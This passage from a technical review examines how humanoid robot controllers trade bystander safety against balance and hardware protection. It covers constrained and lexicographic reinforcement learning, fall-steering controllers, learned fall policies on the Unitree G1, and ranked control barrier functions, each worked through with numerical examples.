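Here cᵢ is how far the robot exceeds limit i, cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of the worst recent violations, and pᵢ is a ceiling the designer chooses. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ instead of making a random draw, so a small violation reduces them only slightly and the robot can learn to correct it.

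In simulation, the resulting policy earned a reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time. Another method, N-P3O, which penalises the policy for exceeding a constraint limit, earned 593 and exceeded the torque limits 8% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues then ran their policies on the real robot, which climbed stairs and a high platform. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applied the method to Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on point-like feet.

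For contact with people, the ceiling p also sets how much future reward a hit can remove. Chane-Sane and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 for most limits. At 0.25, a hit lasting one cycle removes a quarter of the robot's future reward. If a step is certain to hit someone and certain to prevent a fall, training favours it whenever the risk of falling without it is above 25%. Only a ceiling of 1, which they used for knee and body collisions and for foot forces, rules the step out, and that brings back the problem of timing. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that earlier work with this method had not examined how the terminations interact with reward design.

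### Limiting the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward and gives it a budget. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

where Cₜ is the cost in cycle t, γ is the discount and d is the limit. The designer can state the limit in physical units, such as contacts per hour, and doesn't need to guess a weight. The lunar paper cites two studies of legged robots that found such limits easier to interpret and tune than penalties.

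Wang and colleagues applied this to a G1 that senses its surroundings with lidar. The cost is 1 in every cycle when an obstacle, including a person, is within 0.8 m of the robot, and the limit is zero. The reward is highest when the robot is 1.2 m from a person, and it drops when the robot moves quickly toward anything. They report that the real robot moved safely around still and moving obstacles.

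The costs for exceeding a joint limit and for the robot colliding with itself have limits of zero, as does the cost for getting too close to a person. Oddly, this formally gives the robot's hardware the same priority as the distance to a person, while no reward or limit is specifically about falling. The algorithm, P3O, enforces each limit by subtracting a penalty with an adjustable weight when the expected cost is too high. When a push forces the robot to break one limit or another, those weights influence which one it breaks.

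A limit above zero permits more harm than it may seem to. *LOCU* (2026), which trains simulated legged robots to stay within several limits at once, calculates each limit, d, by multiplying a tolerated cost per cycle by 1/(1 − γ). Suppose a designer applies this method to contact with people and tolerates contact in 0.1% of cycles, so that d is 0.1. A robot running at 50 cycles a second would be allowed 180 cycles of contact an hour, or 36 hits if each lasts 0.1 s.

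Averages can also hide rare, severe injuries. If the designer counts a broken bone as 1,000 light touches, a policy that breaks a bone every 28 hours and otherwise touches nobody has about the same hourly average as one that lightly touches people 36 times an hour and never hurts them. If the designer only counts contacts, a limit of 36 an hour would allow 36 broken bones an hour.

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) distinguishes limits on an average from limits on the probability of an event. With a probability limit, the designer can set a much lower limit for severe injuries than for touches. According to the paper, a limit of zero is hard to satisfy because both the policy and the world are partly random. The designer could also limit the average cost of the worst 1% of hours. This figure is 36 for the policy that only touches people and 1,000 for the one that breaks bones,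 so the designer can now distinguish the two policies.

The safety limits in *LOCU* apply to the robot's own body. Its torso must stay within 15 degrees of vertical, and its centre of mass must stay above a minimum height. If a designer added a limit on hitting people, a hard push could leave the robot unable to stay within the posture limits without hitting someone. Each limit applies only on average, so the policy could still meet them all over many hours by hitting someone after some pushes and falling after others. The limits would not determine which it does when a particular person is nearby.

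### Putting people strictly first

Lexicographic reinforcement learning removes the exchange rate between goals. It ranks them the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this as a series of filters. Starting with all possible policies, filter i keeps those that satisfy

(best Jᵢ among the remaining policies) − Jᵢ ≤ εᵢ

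where Jᵢ is a policy's score on goal i and εᵢ is a tolerance. With tolerances of zero this is strict priority. A designer could make the first goal avoiding harm to people, the second staying upright and the third sparing the hardware.

Taken literally, this ranking produces a robot that doesn't walk. A robot sitting on the floor with its motors off hits nobody, and no walking robot can quite match that, so with a tolerance of zero the first filter would remove every policy that walks near people. The designer therefore has to tolerate some harm, which brings back a budget like the one in constrained reinforcement learning. The method still has one advantage over a fixed limit, which may be impossible to meet. It measures the budget from the best achievable score, so at least one policy always qualifies.

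Ranking people first also doesn't determine whether the robot should step or fall, since both can hurt the bystander. Suppose stepping is certain to cause an injury of severity 2, while falling has a 60% chance of causing one of severity 5. The expected harm is 2 for the step and 3 for the fall, so the robot should step. If the person is alert and the fall has only a 20% chance of hitting them, its expected harm drops to 1, and the robot should fall. Neither decision depends on the robot's own balance or hardware. The designer needs an estimate of how badly each option would hurt the person.

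Lexicographic algorithms are also less mature than those for ordinary rewards. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain that this equation doesn't apply to earlier lexicographic methods, which therefore lack guarantees and sometimes fail to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they test on benchmark problems. Published tests on walking robots seem to be rare or nonexistent. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) takes a related approach with legged robots and lets engineers set different constraints in deployment than in training.

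### When the policy cannot sense anyone

None of these remedies can make a robot avoid a person it cannot sense. If the policy's inputs are the same whether or not someone is standing there, its commands will be the same too. Training can only adjust those commands to how often people are in the way on average.

Suppose a bystander is in the path of the recovery step after 1% of pushes, and the penalty for a hit is 1,000. The expected penalty for a sudden step is then 10, so the threshold is again 10 percentage points. The same threshold applies in an empty room, where the robot would sometimes fall needlessly, and in front of a child. To stop the robot from ever stepping into someone, the designer would have to set the penalty above 10,000. The robot would then take no sudden steps and would fall after every hard push, sometimes onto a bystander.

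Some policies sense their surroundings. Wang and colleagues give theirs a summary of the lidar scan, and they warn that a map of ground heights would miss the upper bodies of people nearby. *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes* (2026) gives its policy a set of collision-free directions calculated from the obstacles around the robot. With this policy, a real robot squeezed through narrow gaps and crouched under low obstacles. However, a policy trained only to avoid obstacles may treat a person like a wall, even though a robot losing its balance should lean on a wall rather than a person.

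A blind robot can still become less dangerous if its reward limits how fast and how hard it moves. Unitree's code already penalises joint speed, but too weakly to affect a recovery step. A hip turning at 5 radians per second and a knee at 8 reduce the reward by 0.089 per cycle, or about 1.3 over 0.3 s. A fall reduces it by 165, so a fast step increases the expected reward even if it cuts the risk of falling by only one percentage point. A much larger penalty would lead to more falls, since recovering from a hard push takes a fast step. Isaac Lab also has a function that penalises joints for exceeding a speed limit, but the penalty stops increasing once a joint is 1 radian per second over the limit.

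Force limits have a similar minimum. Chane-Sane and colleagues limited the force on each foot to keep the robot from hitting the ground too hard, and a softer landing would also help anyone whose toes were underneath. But a 66 kg robot standing on one leg puts about 650 newtons on that foot, so it can't walk with a limit lower than that.

Strict limits make more sense for the arms, which normally carry none of the robot's weight. Koolen estimates that even the whole upper body contributes little to stopping a fall. Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, whether or not the robot has detected anyone nearby.

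A policy can also learn to give way after a collision, because a blocked leg changes its joint readings. At the 2.2 m/s in the pendulum example, the foot travels about 4 cm in one control cycle, so the robot could begin to ease off almost immediately, though only after the initial impact. Learning this requires simulated obstacles that push back realistically. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, a robot maker's account of training its own walking policy, reports that changing the reward was not enough to make the policy work on the real robot. The engineers first had to make the simulated motors, timing and sensor inputs match the hardware more closely.

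## Controllers that decide how and where a robot falls

A full-sized humanoid that loses its balance takes most of a second to reach the floor, and its motors usually still work during that time. A fall controller is software that takes over once a fall is unavoidable and uses the motors to shape the landing. It can influence where the robot lands, which matters most for the safety of people nearby, and which parts land first, which matters most for limiting damage to the robot. Between 2009 and 2014, researchers at the Honda Research Institute worked mainly on where the robot lands. Since 2025, other groups have trained fall policies mainly to protect the robot's parts.

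### Turning a fall away from someone

In *Safe Fall* (2009), Yun, Goswami and Sakagami simulated a robot, similar to Honda's Asimo, that changed the direction of its fall to avoid a person or object. As far as they knew, no earlier controller had attempted this.

Their method changes which edge or corner of the support area the robot topples over. In the pendulum model, the robot falls along the line from its centre of pressure to its capture point. Lifting or moving a foot shifts the centre of pressure, which changes the direction of that line.

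The robot in the earlier example was pushed forward at 0.8 m/s, which put its capture point 0.24 m ahead of its ankles. Suppose its toes are 0.2 m ahead of the ankles and the inner edge of each foot is 0.05 m from the midline. With both feet down, it topples straight ahead over its toes. If it could lift its right foot instantly, it would topple over the inner front corner of its left foot instead. The capture point is 0.04 m ahead of that corner and 0.05 m to its right, so the robot would fall about 51 degrees to the right of straight ahead. After a push of 1.2 m/s, the capture point is 0.36 m ahead of the ankles, and lifting the foot turns the fall by only 17 degrees.

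The closer the person is, the further the fall has to turn. If the falling robot is 0.6 m wide and the person 0.5 m wide, the robot's path must pass at least 0.55 m from the person's centre. For someone at distance d, that requires a turn of arcsin(0.55/d), which is 27 degrees at 1.2 m and 58 degrees at 0.65 m. Lifting a foot after the milder push would turn the fall enough to miss a person at 1.2 m but not one at 0.65 m.

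Goswami and colleagues' controller tries the simplest options first. If the robot is already falling into an empty space, it locks its joints and goes down as a rigid body. Otherwise the controller considers lifting a leg or planting a foot somewhere new. To choose the new spot, it estimates how far the free foot can travel in the time left, divides that area into 5 cm squares and predicts which way the robot would fall if the foot landed in each square at various angles. It scores every direction, half on how safe the direction is and half on how close it is to the middle of a gap between objects.

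When no step is good enough, the controller also uses inertia shaping, which means moving the limbs and torso so that the body's mass is distributed differently. A matrix I describes how the mass is spread around the centre of pressure. The controller picks a small rotation R that would tip the robot away from the object and calculates the matrix the robot would have if its whole body turned that way:

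I_d = R I R⁻¹.

It then moves the joints at speeds

θ̇ = J⁺(I_d − I),

where J describes how each joint's motion changes I, and J⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which gives the joint speeds that best produce the desired change. The moving limbs generate angular momentum, and this nudges the rest of the robot in the desired direction. The arms and torso can start while the legs are still stepping.

In the main simulation, a robot 1.3 m tall and weighing 54 kg stood 1.2 m from an object. A push of 200 newtons forward and 50 newtons to the right, lasting 0.1 s, would have brought its head down on the object. Taking a step turned the fall by 100 degrees, so the robot fell to its right. When it followed the step with inertia shaping, it bent backward and turned the fall by 180 degrees, away from the object.

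With four objects around it, the robot only had to lift a leg after a forward push of 210 newtons. At 235 newtons it had to take a step and move its arms, and after a sideways push of 370 newtons it had to use its whole body.

Goswami and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot, the NAO, which is 57 cm tall and weighs 5.2 kg. They divided the half-circle in front of it into four sectors, put dolls in three of them and pushed the robot from behind with a machine. In the four arrangements they show, the robot fell into the empty sector each time. But the hardware was less precise than the simulation. Lifting the right leg should have turned the fall by 114 degrees but turned it by only about 90, because the robot rolled from the corner of its foot onto the edge. Overloaded motors sometimes stalled, so the same push did not always produce the same fall.

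These results show that a robot can redirect a fall in under a second, but the system tested is far from one that would protect people. The controller received the position and size of every object and assumed that none of them moved. The robot was standing still when pushed, except in a few simulations of very slow walking. The scores depend only on the objects' positions and sizes, so a child counts the same as a chair of that size. If no direction is completely clear, the controller picks the one closest to a gap, even if the robot would then hit the child instead of the chair.

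Goswami and colleagues expected a larger robot to do better because it falls more slowly and has more time to step. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a full-sized robot.

### People first, but only after balance is lost

Lee and Goswami's *Fall on Backpack* (2013) puts avoiding people and objects ahead of protecting the robot's hardware, as does the work of Goswami and colleagues. The robot limits damage to itself only when it falls in an open space. In the controller design of Goswami and colleagues, the software checks whether anything is within reach, then chooses either a fall that avoids it or one that limits damage to the robot. This gives people strict priority over the robot, but it ranks objects equally with people.

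Lee and Goswami's own controller is designed for open space. It makes a simulated 1.2 m, 50 kg robot land on a sturdy backpack. As the robot topples sideways, it swings its free leg around the line from its foot to its centre of mass. Little external torque acts about that line, so the torso turns the opposite way and brings the backpack toward the floor. Bending backward also helps. The controller starts when the robot leans more than 15 degrees and has about 0.4 s to act. It can't bring the backpack underneath in a forward fall.

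This spin changes which part of the robot hits the ground but has little effect on where the robot lands. In principle, a robot could step to steer its fall away from a person and also spin to protect its hardware. But both movements use the free leg, and a leg swinging around the body could hit someone. Lee and Goswami assume that nobody is nearby and leave a combined controller to future work.

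In a Honda patent, *Intelligent stepping for humanoid fall direction change*, the fall controller starts only when the robot crosses a "fall trigger boundary". This boundary surrounds the states, described by quantities such as lean angle and the position of the centre of mass, from which a separate balance controller can still recover. The patent lists a human child among the things the robot might need to avoid, but the balance controller chooses the steps until the robot crosses the boundary, and the patent doesn't require it to consider where the child is.

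This does not solve the central problem. In the earlier example, a robot pushed at 0.8 m/s can recover by stepping 0.65 m forward, where someone is standing. Because recovery is possible, the robot is still inside the boundary and the balance controller takes the step. If the person's leg blocks the foot, the robot may then cross the boundary, which would start the fall controller only after the robot has hit them.

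Better balance widens this gap, because a robot that can recover from harder pushes will handle more of them with a step that doesn't account for people. The push in Honda's main simulation was only about 21 newton-seconds, while the Booster T1 in Chen and colleagues' tests stayed up after blows of up to roughly 53. A robot that balanced as well as the T1 would probably have responded to Honda's push by stepping forward, toward the object, without needing the fall controller.

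One remedy would be for the software to treat balance as lost whenever every step that would restore it lands on a person. The robot would first look for a recovery in another direction, perhaps using two steps. If it found none, it would start steering its fall without trying the blocked step. The robot would sometimes fall and damage its hardware when it could have stayed up, but that follows from Honda's own ranking.

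### Learned falls on the Unitree G1

Three recent projects trained fall policies and tested them on Unitree's G1: *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), and *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Unlike ordinary walking policies, these are trained on what happens during the fall.

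| | Meng and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Azulay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A separate fall predictor | None; one policy balances, falls and gets up | None built in; switched on at a 20-degree tilt in real falls |
| Sensors | Robot's own body | Robot's own body | Robot's own body and a depth camera |
| Main penalties for a bad landing | Contact force, weighted by body part; loads on joints | Collisions; sudden changes in momentum and force | Unwanted contacts; sudden changes in momentum and force |
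| Human examples used in training | None | 5 | 9 |

Meng and colleagues trained their controller with a reward that weights contact force by body part. The weight is 1,000 for vulnerable parts such as the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. They based these weights on how much each part costs to replace and how much the robot depends on it. Training took 280 hours of GPU time, first with random falling poses and then with realistic falls that the group had produced by disturbing a walking policy.

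In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the highest contact force averaged 4,036 newtons if the walking policy kept running, 3,138 if the robot switched to damping, and 1,279 with the fall policy. The group's reported 68% reduction is relative to the walking policy, and the reduction relative to damping is 59%. On the real robot, they measured impulse over 0.1 s instead of peak force, and the fall policy reduced it by 22% compared with damping. These figures are compatible, because a longer, softer landing can greatly reduce the peak force without reducing the total impulse much. But nobody has confirmed the large reduction in peak force on hardware.

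The comparison is also relevant to the G1 that bloodied a man's nose. In Meng and colleagues' simulations, leaving the walking policy on during a fall doubled the peak joint torque compared with damping (613 against 304 newton-metres). *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) also found that a G1's walking policy caused higher contact forces in a fall than holding a fixed pose. Turning the walking policy off once a fall is certain would therefore protect the robot, and would probably make it thrash less near people.

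Xu and colleagues aimed to give humanoids "a single instinct for self-preservation". They picked out key poses for the robot to imitate from five videos of people falling and getting up. They then used reinforcement learning to adapt the movements to the robot's body, with penalties for hard landings. They combined the results into one policy that, several times a second, looks up the stored pose that best suits the robot's recent movements. When someone unbalances the real G1, it turns to fall on its side, cushions the landing with an arm and stands up again. When its motors lost power for half a second, it regained its balance without falling.

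The evidence for softer landings is weaker here. Simulated robots that went limp had the highest forces on the torso, sometimes above 400 newtons. But the robot's peak internal joint force averaged 41.2 newtons with the full method and 42.4 with a simpler policy that closely imitates the human movements. Individual falls varied by about 17 newtons either way, so this comparison doesn't show that penalizing hard landings reduced forces much more than imitation alone.

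Azulay and colleagues added a depth camera to the robot's head so it can prepare for uneven ground. They first trained one policy on exact measurements of the terrain, then trained another to imitate it using only the camera and the robot's own sensors. On simulated slopes, stairs and rough ground, the robot recovered and stayed up in 90.5% of falls with the camera and 71.2% without it. They report that vision also lowered contact forces. The peak averaged 2,000 newtons, compared with 2,400 for a variant that processed the terrain and the target pose separately. When the group pushed the real robot toward stairs, it caught itself on them with its arms. They ran five trials of each kind, which is too few to estimate how often the method fails.

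### How much warning there is

A fall controller can help a bystander only if it starts before the robot reaches them. *SafeFall* uses a small neural network to predict falls from the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements. Meng and colleagues trained it on simulated walks disturbed by pushes, slips, trips, delays and faulty readings. They labelled the first two-thirds of each fall as safe and the last 0.2 s as falling, and left out the ambiguous part in between. The predictor gave 0.41 s of warning on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable moments.

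We can estimate where the robot is at that point by treating it as a rigid rod of length L that topples from rest. The time it takes to go from a tilt angle θ to the floor is

t = (2/√(6g/L)) · ln(tan 22.5° / tan(θ/4)).

A falling rod 1.3 m long, the height of a G1, has tilted about 24 degrees by 0.41 s before impact. At that point the top of the robot has already moved 0.52 m, and it will reach someone standing 0.65 m away 0.07 s later. That is three or four control cycles, far too little time for a step. Someone 1.2 m away has about 0.32 s. A robot that was pushed hard moves somewhat differently, but the warning comes similarly late.

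The group got earlier warnings by labelling the last 0.4 s of each fall as falling. The average warning rose to 0.70 s, and the share of false alarms rose to 0.16%. In the rod model, the robot leans only 9 degrees at the time of the warning and needs another 0.36 s to reach the person at 0.65 m. This is slightly longer than the 0.3 s that Koolen gives for a quick step, so the robot might be able to turn its fall in time.

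But a false alarm makes a robot fall unnecessarily, perhaps onto someone. At 50 predictions a second, a rate of 0.06% would mean 108 wrong predictions an hour, and 0.16% would mean 288. The rate in normal walking should be much lower, since the simulated robots were under heavy disturbance, and the predictor raised no false alarms in the group's push tests on the real robot. Meng and colleagues suggest early detection where protecting the hardware matters most and later detection where false alarms would do more harm. For robots near people, designers would have to weigh the injuries that earlier detection prevents against those that unnecessary falls cause.

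The predictor also learns to predict failures for only one walking policy, so the group had to retrain it when they switched to a policy with a different gait. One policy might avoid a fall that another could not. Honda's boundary likewise depends on the balance controller.

### If someone is standing there

None of these three policies represents bystanders. Two of them, like Unitree's walking policy, sense only the robot's own body. The third, by Azulay and colleagues, uses a depth camera that would register a person as a shape, but its training terrains contained no people. A policy that has learned to catch itself on nearby surfaces might put its hands on a person as it would on a step. No one seems to have published a test of this, so the robot's reaction is hard to predict.

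Adding people to the simulation without changing the rewards could make matters worse. Meng and colleagues penalize force on the robot, regardless of what it lands on, and people are softer than floors. If a person takes five times as long as concrete to stop the robot, the average force falls to a fifth, so the policy would earn more reward by landing on the person. To prevent this, a designer would have to penalize the force on the person separately and much more heavily.

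An arm-braced landing affects people differently depending on where they are. In the rod model, the top of a falling G1 would hit someone 0.65 m away at a height of 1.1 m and a speed of 2.3 m/s, and someone 1.2 m away at a height of 0.5 m and a speed of 4.9 m/s. Arms reaching toward the floor would hit the nearer person before the head did, and they may be stiff so that they can support the robot's weight. By contrast, the *SafeFall* policy usually pulls in the legs and lowers the pelvis first, which shortens the robot's reach and might spare someone farther away.

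Shi and colleagues' G1 bends its arms into triangles that distribute the force of landing over several joints, and spreads its legs to lower its body and reduce sliding. The triangles protect the robot's arms, but an elbow could still press much of the robot's weight onto a person underneath. The group cites damage to surrounding objects as a reason for the work, but its reward covers only the robot's motion and the loads on its own body. One of the group's measures, the kinetic energy of each body part during the fall, would also be useful for assessing the danger to bystanders, because a part with less energy can do less damage to whatever it hits. The trained policy had the lowest kinetic energy of the four methods tested.

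A sideways landing might help someone directly in front of the robot but endanger someone beside it, whom a forward fall would normally miss. It might also help nobody, because a robot can turn onto its side while still travelling forward. Either way, Xu and colleagues' policy can't account for a child standing on that side.

A robot can still hurt people after it lands. The policies of Xu and Azulay and their colleagues make the robot stand up immediately, pushing against the ground with its arms and legs. If someone is lying next to the robot or trapped under it, the robot should stay down and relax its joints until a person or a sensor confirms that the space is clear, since waiting only delays its recovery.

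Padding can protect both the robot and bystanders without the robot having to detect anyone. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines padding with a policy that learned from expert demonstrations to turn the robot so that the padded areas hit the ground first. If a person is in the way, the same padding may soften the blow if it covers the part of the robot that hits them. In an older method, *Tripod Fall*, the robot reduces the impact by catching itself with its free foot and both hands while its centre of mass is still fairly high. However, it needs clear floor in front of it for all three contacts, and a bystander may be standing there.

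Research on steering falls around people seems to have largely stopped after Honda's work. Xu and colleagues cite both the 2009 and 2014 papers, but summarize them as steering the body toward "safer contact regions", without mentioning the people the method was meant to avoid. Part of the reason for the decline may be that laboratories pay for broken robots and can easily measure the forces on them, whereas testing a fall around people requires dummies, reliable person detection and a way to score injuries.

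The learned policies could still be a starting point. In *Robot Crash Course* (2025), Strauch, Müller and colleagues trained a two-legged Disney robot to land in whatever final pose a user requests while protecting its most fragile parts. It can end up on its front even when it stumbles backward. The policy ignores compass heading and has no target for where on the floor to land, but it shows that a fall policy can follow instructions given at run time. A designer could replace the requested pose with the directions of nearby people relative to the robot, and penalize landing in those directions. Training would need simulated people who move, and the robot would need to sense people on all sides, because a forward-facing head camera cannot show who is behind it.

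## Caltech's controller that ranks its safety constraints

Designers can also write a ranking into a controller as an ordered list of constraints, which the software enforces in every control cycle. *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (Lee, Kim and Ames, 2023) describes such a controller, built at Caltech for a four-legged robot. Its list ranks regions of the floor by how dangerous they are to enter. It does not rank people against the robot's balance, and the obstacles in the tests were boxes and artificial turf. But the method works with any constraint that has the right mathematical form, so we can apply it to a recovery step that would hit a bystander.

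### Finding the nearest safe command

The method starts from a function h of the robot's state x (its position and velocity). The function is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. To keep the robot safe, the controller has to choose a command u for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large and more slowly as it nears zero. At zero, h cannot fall, and below zero it must rise. Engineers call h a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one command meets the condition.

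Suppose the command u is a wheeled robot's speed toward a person, and the designer wants the robot to stay at least 0.5 m away. Then h is the distance minus 0.5 m, and ḣ is −u. If α(h) = h, the speed in metres per second can't exceed h in metres. The limit is 1.5 m/s when the person is 2 m away and 0.25 m/s at 0.75 m. At 0.4 m, the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster.

The robot usually has another controller that already supplies a desired command u*. The software then looks for the closest command that is safe:

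minimize ‖u* − u‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

If the desired speed is 1 m/s, the software leaves it unchanged at 2 m and cuts it to 0.25 m/s at 0.75 m. This kind of problem is a quadratic program because it minimizes a square subject to a constraint that is linear in u, and computers can solve small ones within a control cycle. Software that corrects another controller's commands as little as possible like this is called a safety filter.

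Real robots can't change speed instantly, so an acceleration command has no immediate effect on ḣ when h depends only on position. Designers then have to include velocity in h or differentiate h a second time. The barriers that Lee and colleagues list depend only on position, although their commands are accelerations, so a working version needs a fix of this kind.

The wheeled robot can always meet its condition by stopping or reversing. A robot that balances on two legs has no such fallback, so it is much harder to guarantee that a safe command exists.

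### When two barriers leave no command

A ranking matters when a robot has two barriers and no command meets both conditions. For example, a robot in a corridor should stay off turf that extends to the 1.5 m mark, and it must not touch a wall of heavy boxes at the 1 m mark. Let h₁ be the distance left before the wall and h₂ the distance past the end of the turf. When the robot is at the 0.8 m mark, h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is −0.7. With α(h) = h for both, the wall condition limits forward speed to 0.2 m/s, while the turf condition requires at least 0.7 m/s. The quadratic program has no solution, so the software has no command to send.

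Lee and colleagues prove that a robot that satisfies h₁ but violates h₂ can always run into this problem for some choices of α₁ and α₂. Raising h₂ can lower h₁, as it does here because the way off the turf leads toward the wall. A gentler α₂ can postpone the conflict. If α₂(h) = 0.2h, leaving the turf requires only 0.14 m/s, which the wall constraint still allows. But once the robot moves just past the 0.875 m mark, the conditions conflict again.

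*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) gives a test for whether this kind of retuning can help. It checks whether, at every point on the edge of the safe set, some command can keep the robot inside. If there is a point where no command can, the problem is the set itself, and changing h or α won't fix it. Otherwise, any remaining failure comes from the chosen h or α, and changing them may fix it. In the corridor, no position is both in front of the wall and past the turf, so the designer has to decide which constraint to violate.

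### Relaxing the less important constraint

The Caltech group's simpler solution, the relaxed program, adds a slack variable δ, a quantity that lets the software violate a constraint at a stated price:

minimize a‖u* − u‖² + bδ²

subject to ḣ₁ ≥ −α₁(h₁) and ḣ₂ ≥ −α₂(h₂) − δ, with δ ≥ 0.

The condition on h₁ has no slack, so the robot may never violate it. The weights a and b determine how far the controller departs from the desired command to meet the condition on h₂. Suppose the desired command in the corridor is to stand still. If a and b are equal, the robot moves forward at 0.2 m/s, the most the wall permits. If b is a tenth of a, it moves forward at 0.06 m/s. If b is zero, the turf has no effect on the command.

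The group's preferred version, the hierarchical program, has an extra step. The software first finds û₂, the command it would choose if h₂ were the only barrier. It then minimizes the same cost, with the same condition on h₁, but defines δ by

ḣ₂(x, u) + δ = ḣ₂(x, û₂).

Now δ measures how far the robot falls short of what it could have done for h₂ alone.

In the corridor, û₂ is 0.7 m/s, so δ is 0.7 − u in both the relaxed and hierarchical programs, and equal weights produce equal commands. The same is true in most cases where the desired command violates the condition on h₂. The programs differ more when the desired command already meets that condition, because the relaxed program then doesn't penalize losing the spare margin, whereas the hierarchical one penalizes any loss of it.

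With three or more barriers, a designer could put all the slacks into one program and weight each one separately. Lee and colleagues found this "too sensitive and ambiguous", because poorly chosen weights can lead the controller to sacrifice a more important barrier for a less important one. They instead solve a series of programs in order of importance and fix each slack before moving to the next. But the desired command stays in the objective at every stage, so the controller still trades off every barrier except the top one against the robot's task. If people's safety ranked first and balance second, the controller could give up some balance to follow its planned path more closely.

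The weights therefore matter even in a hierarchy. The group fixed a at 1 and let b grow as the robot went deeper into the less dangerous region:

b = γ₀(1 + Δγ·|h₂|) when h₂ is negative, and b = γ₀ otherwise.

To choose γ₀ and Δγ, the researchers drew random pairs, simulated the robot with each and kept the pair with the lowest total penalty. The penalty weights straying from the path at 1, missing the final goal at 1,000 and slack at 0.5. The search therefore favours pairs that get the robot to its destination, and safety in the lower-ranked region counts for comparatively little. That may be acceptable when the region is turf. If the lower-ranked barrier protected people, a designer would need to base the penalty for violating it on injuries rather than on how well the robot completes its route.

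### What the four-legged robot did

In the simulations, a Unitree A1 had 20 seconds to travel from the origin to a point 12 m to one side and 10 m ahead. The more dangerous region was a circle with a radius of 4 m inside a less dangerous one with a radius of 5 m. A straight line to the goal would have crossed both. The relaxed program kept the robot out of the more dangerous region but took it through the middle of the less dangerous one. The hierarchical program made a wider detour and violated the less important barrier less. When the group set the weights too high, the robot strayed so far that it had trouble returning to its path.

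They then tested a real A1 on a smaller course. Boxes that the robot couldn't move marked the dangerous region, turf marked the other, and a lighter box stood in the middle. The robot reached its goal with both programs, but it hit the lighter box with the relaxed program and avoided it with the hierarchical one, which used γ₀ = 5 and Δγ = 1.3.

This shows that a legged robot can follow a ranking in real time, but it is weak evidence that the hierarchical program is better. Lee and colleagues give tuned weights only for that program. Since the two programs often produce the same command when their weights match, much of the difference may come from the weights.

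The ranking also covers only part of the robot's behaviour. The ranked program chooses the body's acceleration across the floor, using a reduced-order model that treats the robot as a point. A separate rule places the feet. A lower layer then chooses joint torques that follow the plan as closely as possible without exceeding the motors' limits or making the feet slip. If staying out of the dangerous region ever required more torque than the motors allow, the robot would enter that region, so the motor limits in effect take priority over even the top-ranked barrier.

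### Applying the ranking to the blocked step

To apply a ranking to the earlier recovery step, let the command be p, the distance ahead at which the robot's ankle lands. After the push of 0.8 m/s, the capture point is 0.65 m ahead by the time the foot can land. The foot can land a little short if the robot then presses down with its toes. If this gains 0.10 m, balance requires

p ≥ 0.55 m.

The person's shin is also 0.65 m away. The robot's toes reach 0.2 m ahead of its ankle, and a margin of 5 cm brings the clearance to 0.25 m, so protecting the person from the foot requires

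p ≤ 0.40 m.

No landing meets both requirements. Suppose the designer gives each a slack and minimizes the weighted squares of the violations:

w₁(p − 0.40)² + w₂(0.55 − p)²

where w₁ is the weight for the person and w₂ the weight for balance. The lowest cost is at

p = (0.40w₁ + 0.55w₂)/(w₁ + w₂).

The table gives the result for several weights and for strict priority.

| Rule | Landing | Intrusion into the clearance | Balance |
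|---|---|---|---|
| Person strictly first | 0.40 m | None by the foot | Lost |
| Person weighted 9 to 1 | 0.415 m | 1.5 cm | Lost |
| Equal weights | 0.475 m | 7.5 cm | Lost |
| Balance weighted 9 to 1 | 0.535 m | 13.5 cm | Lost |
| Balance strictly first | 0.55 m | 15 cm | Kept, if nothing stops the foot |

With equal weights, the robot steps into the person and still falls. Its toes would reach 0.675 m, so the foot hits the shin, and the landing is 7.5 cm short of what balance requires. Changing the weights doesn't help, because any finite positive weights put the foot between 0.40 and 0.55 m, where it violates both requirements.

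Adding the desired command to the objective doesn't help either. If the balance controller's desired landing is at 0.65 m and all three terms have equal weight, the foot lands at 0.53 m. Penalties proportional to the violation, instead of its square, do avoid the compromise. The foot lands at 0.40 m if the person's safety is weighted more heavily and at 0.55 m if balance is. With equal weights, every landing between those two points has the same total penalty.

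Compromise works badly here because balance is nearly all-or-nothing. In the pendulum model, a shortfall of 1 cm grows to about 27 cm within a second. Equal weights halve the shortfall compared with strict priority for the person, but this delays the fall by only about 0.2 s. The delay could help an alert person who is already moving away, but equal weights also make the robot kick them in the shin. A second step could normally make up for a short first one, but after a landing at 0.40 m it would have to reach at least 0.80 m, and the person is in the way.

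Giving the person strict priority prevents the kick, but the robot can't step sideways in this one-dimensional example, so it is certain to fall. It falls toward someone whose shin is 25 cm from its ankle, even though the software has met the foot constraint exactly.

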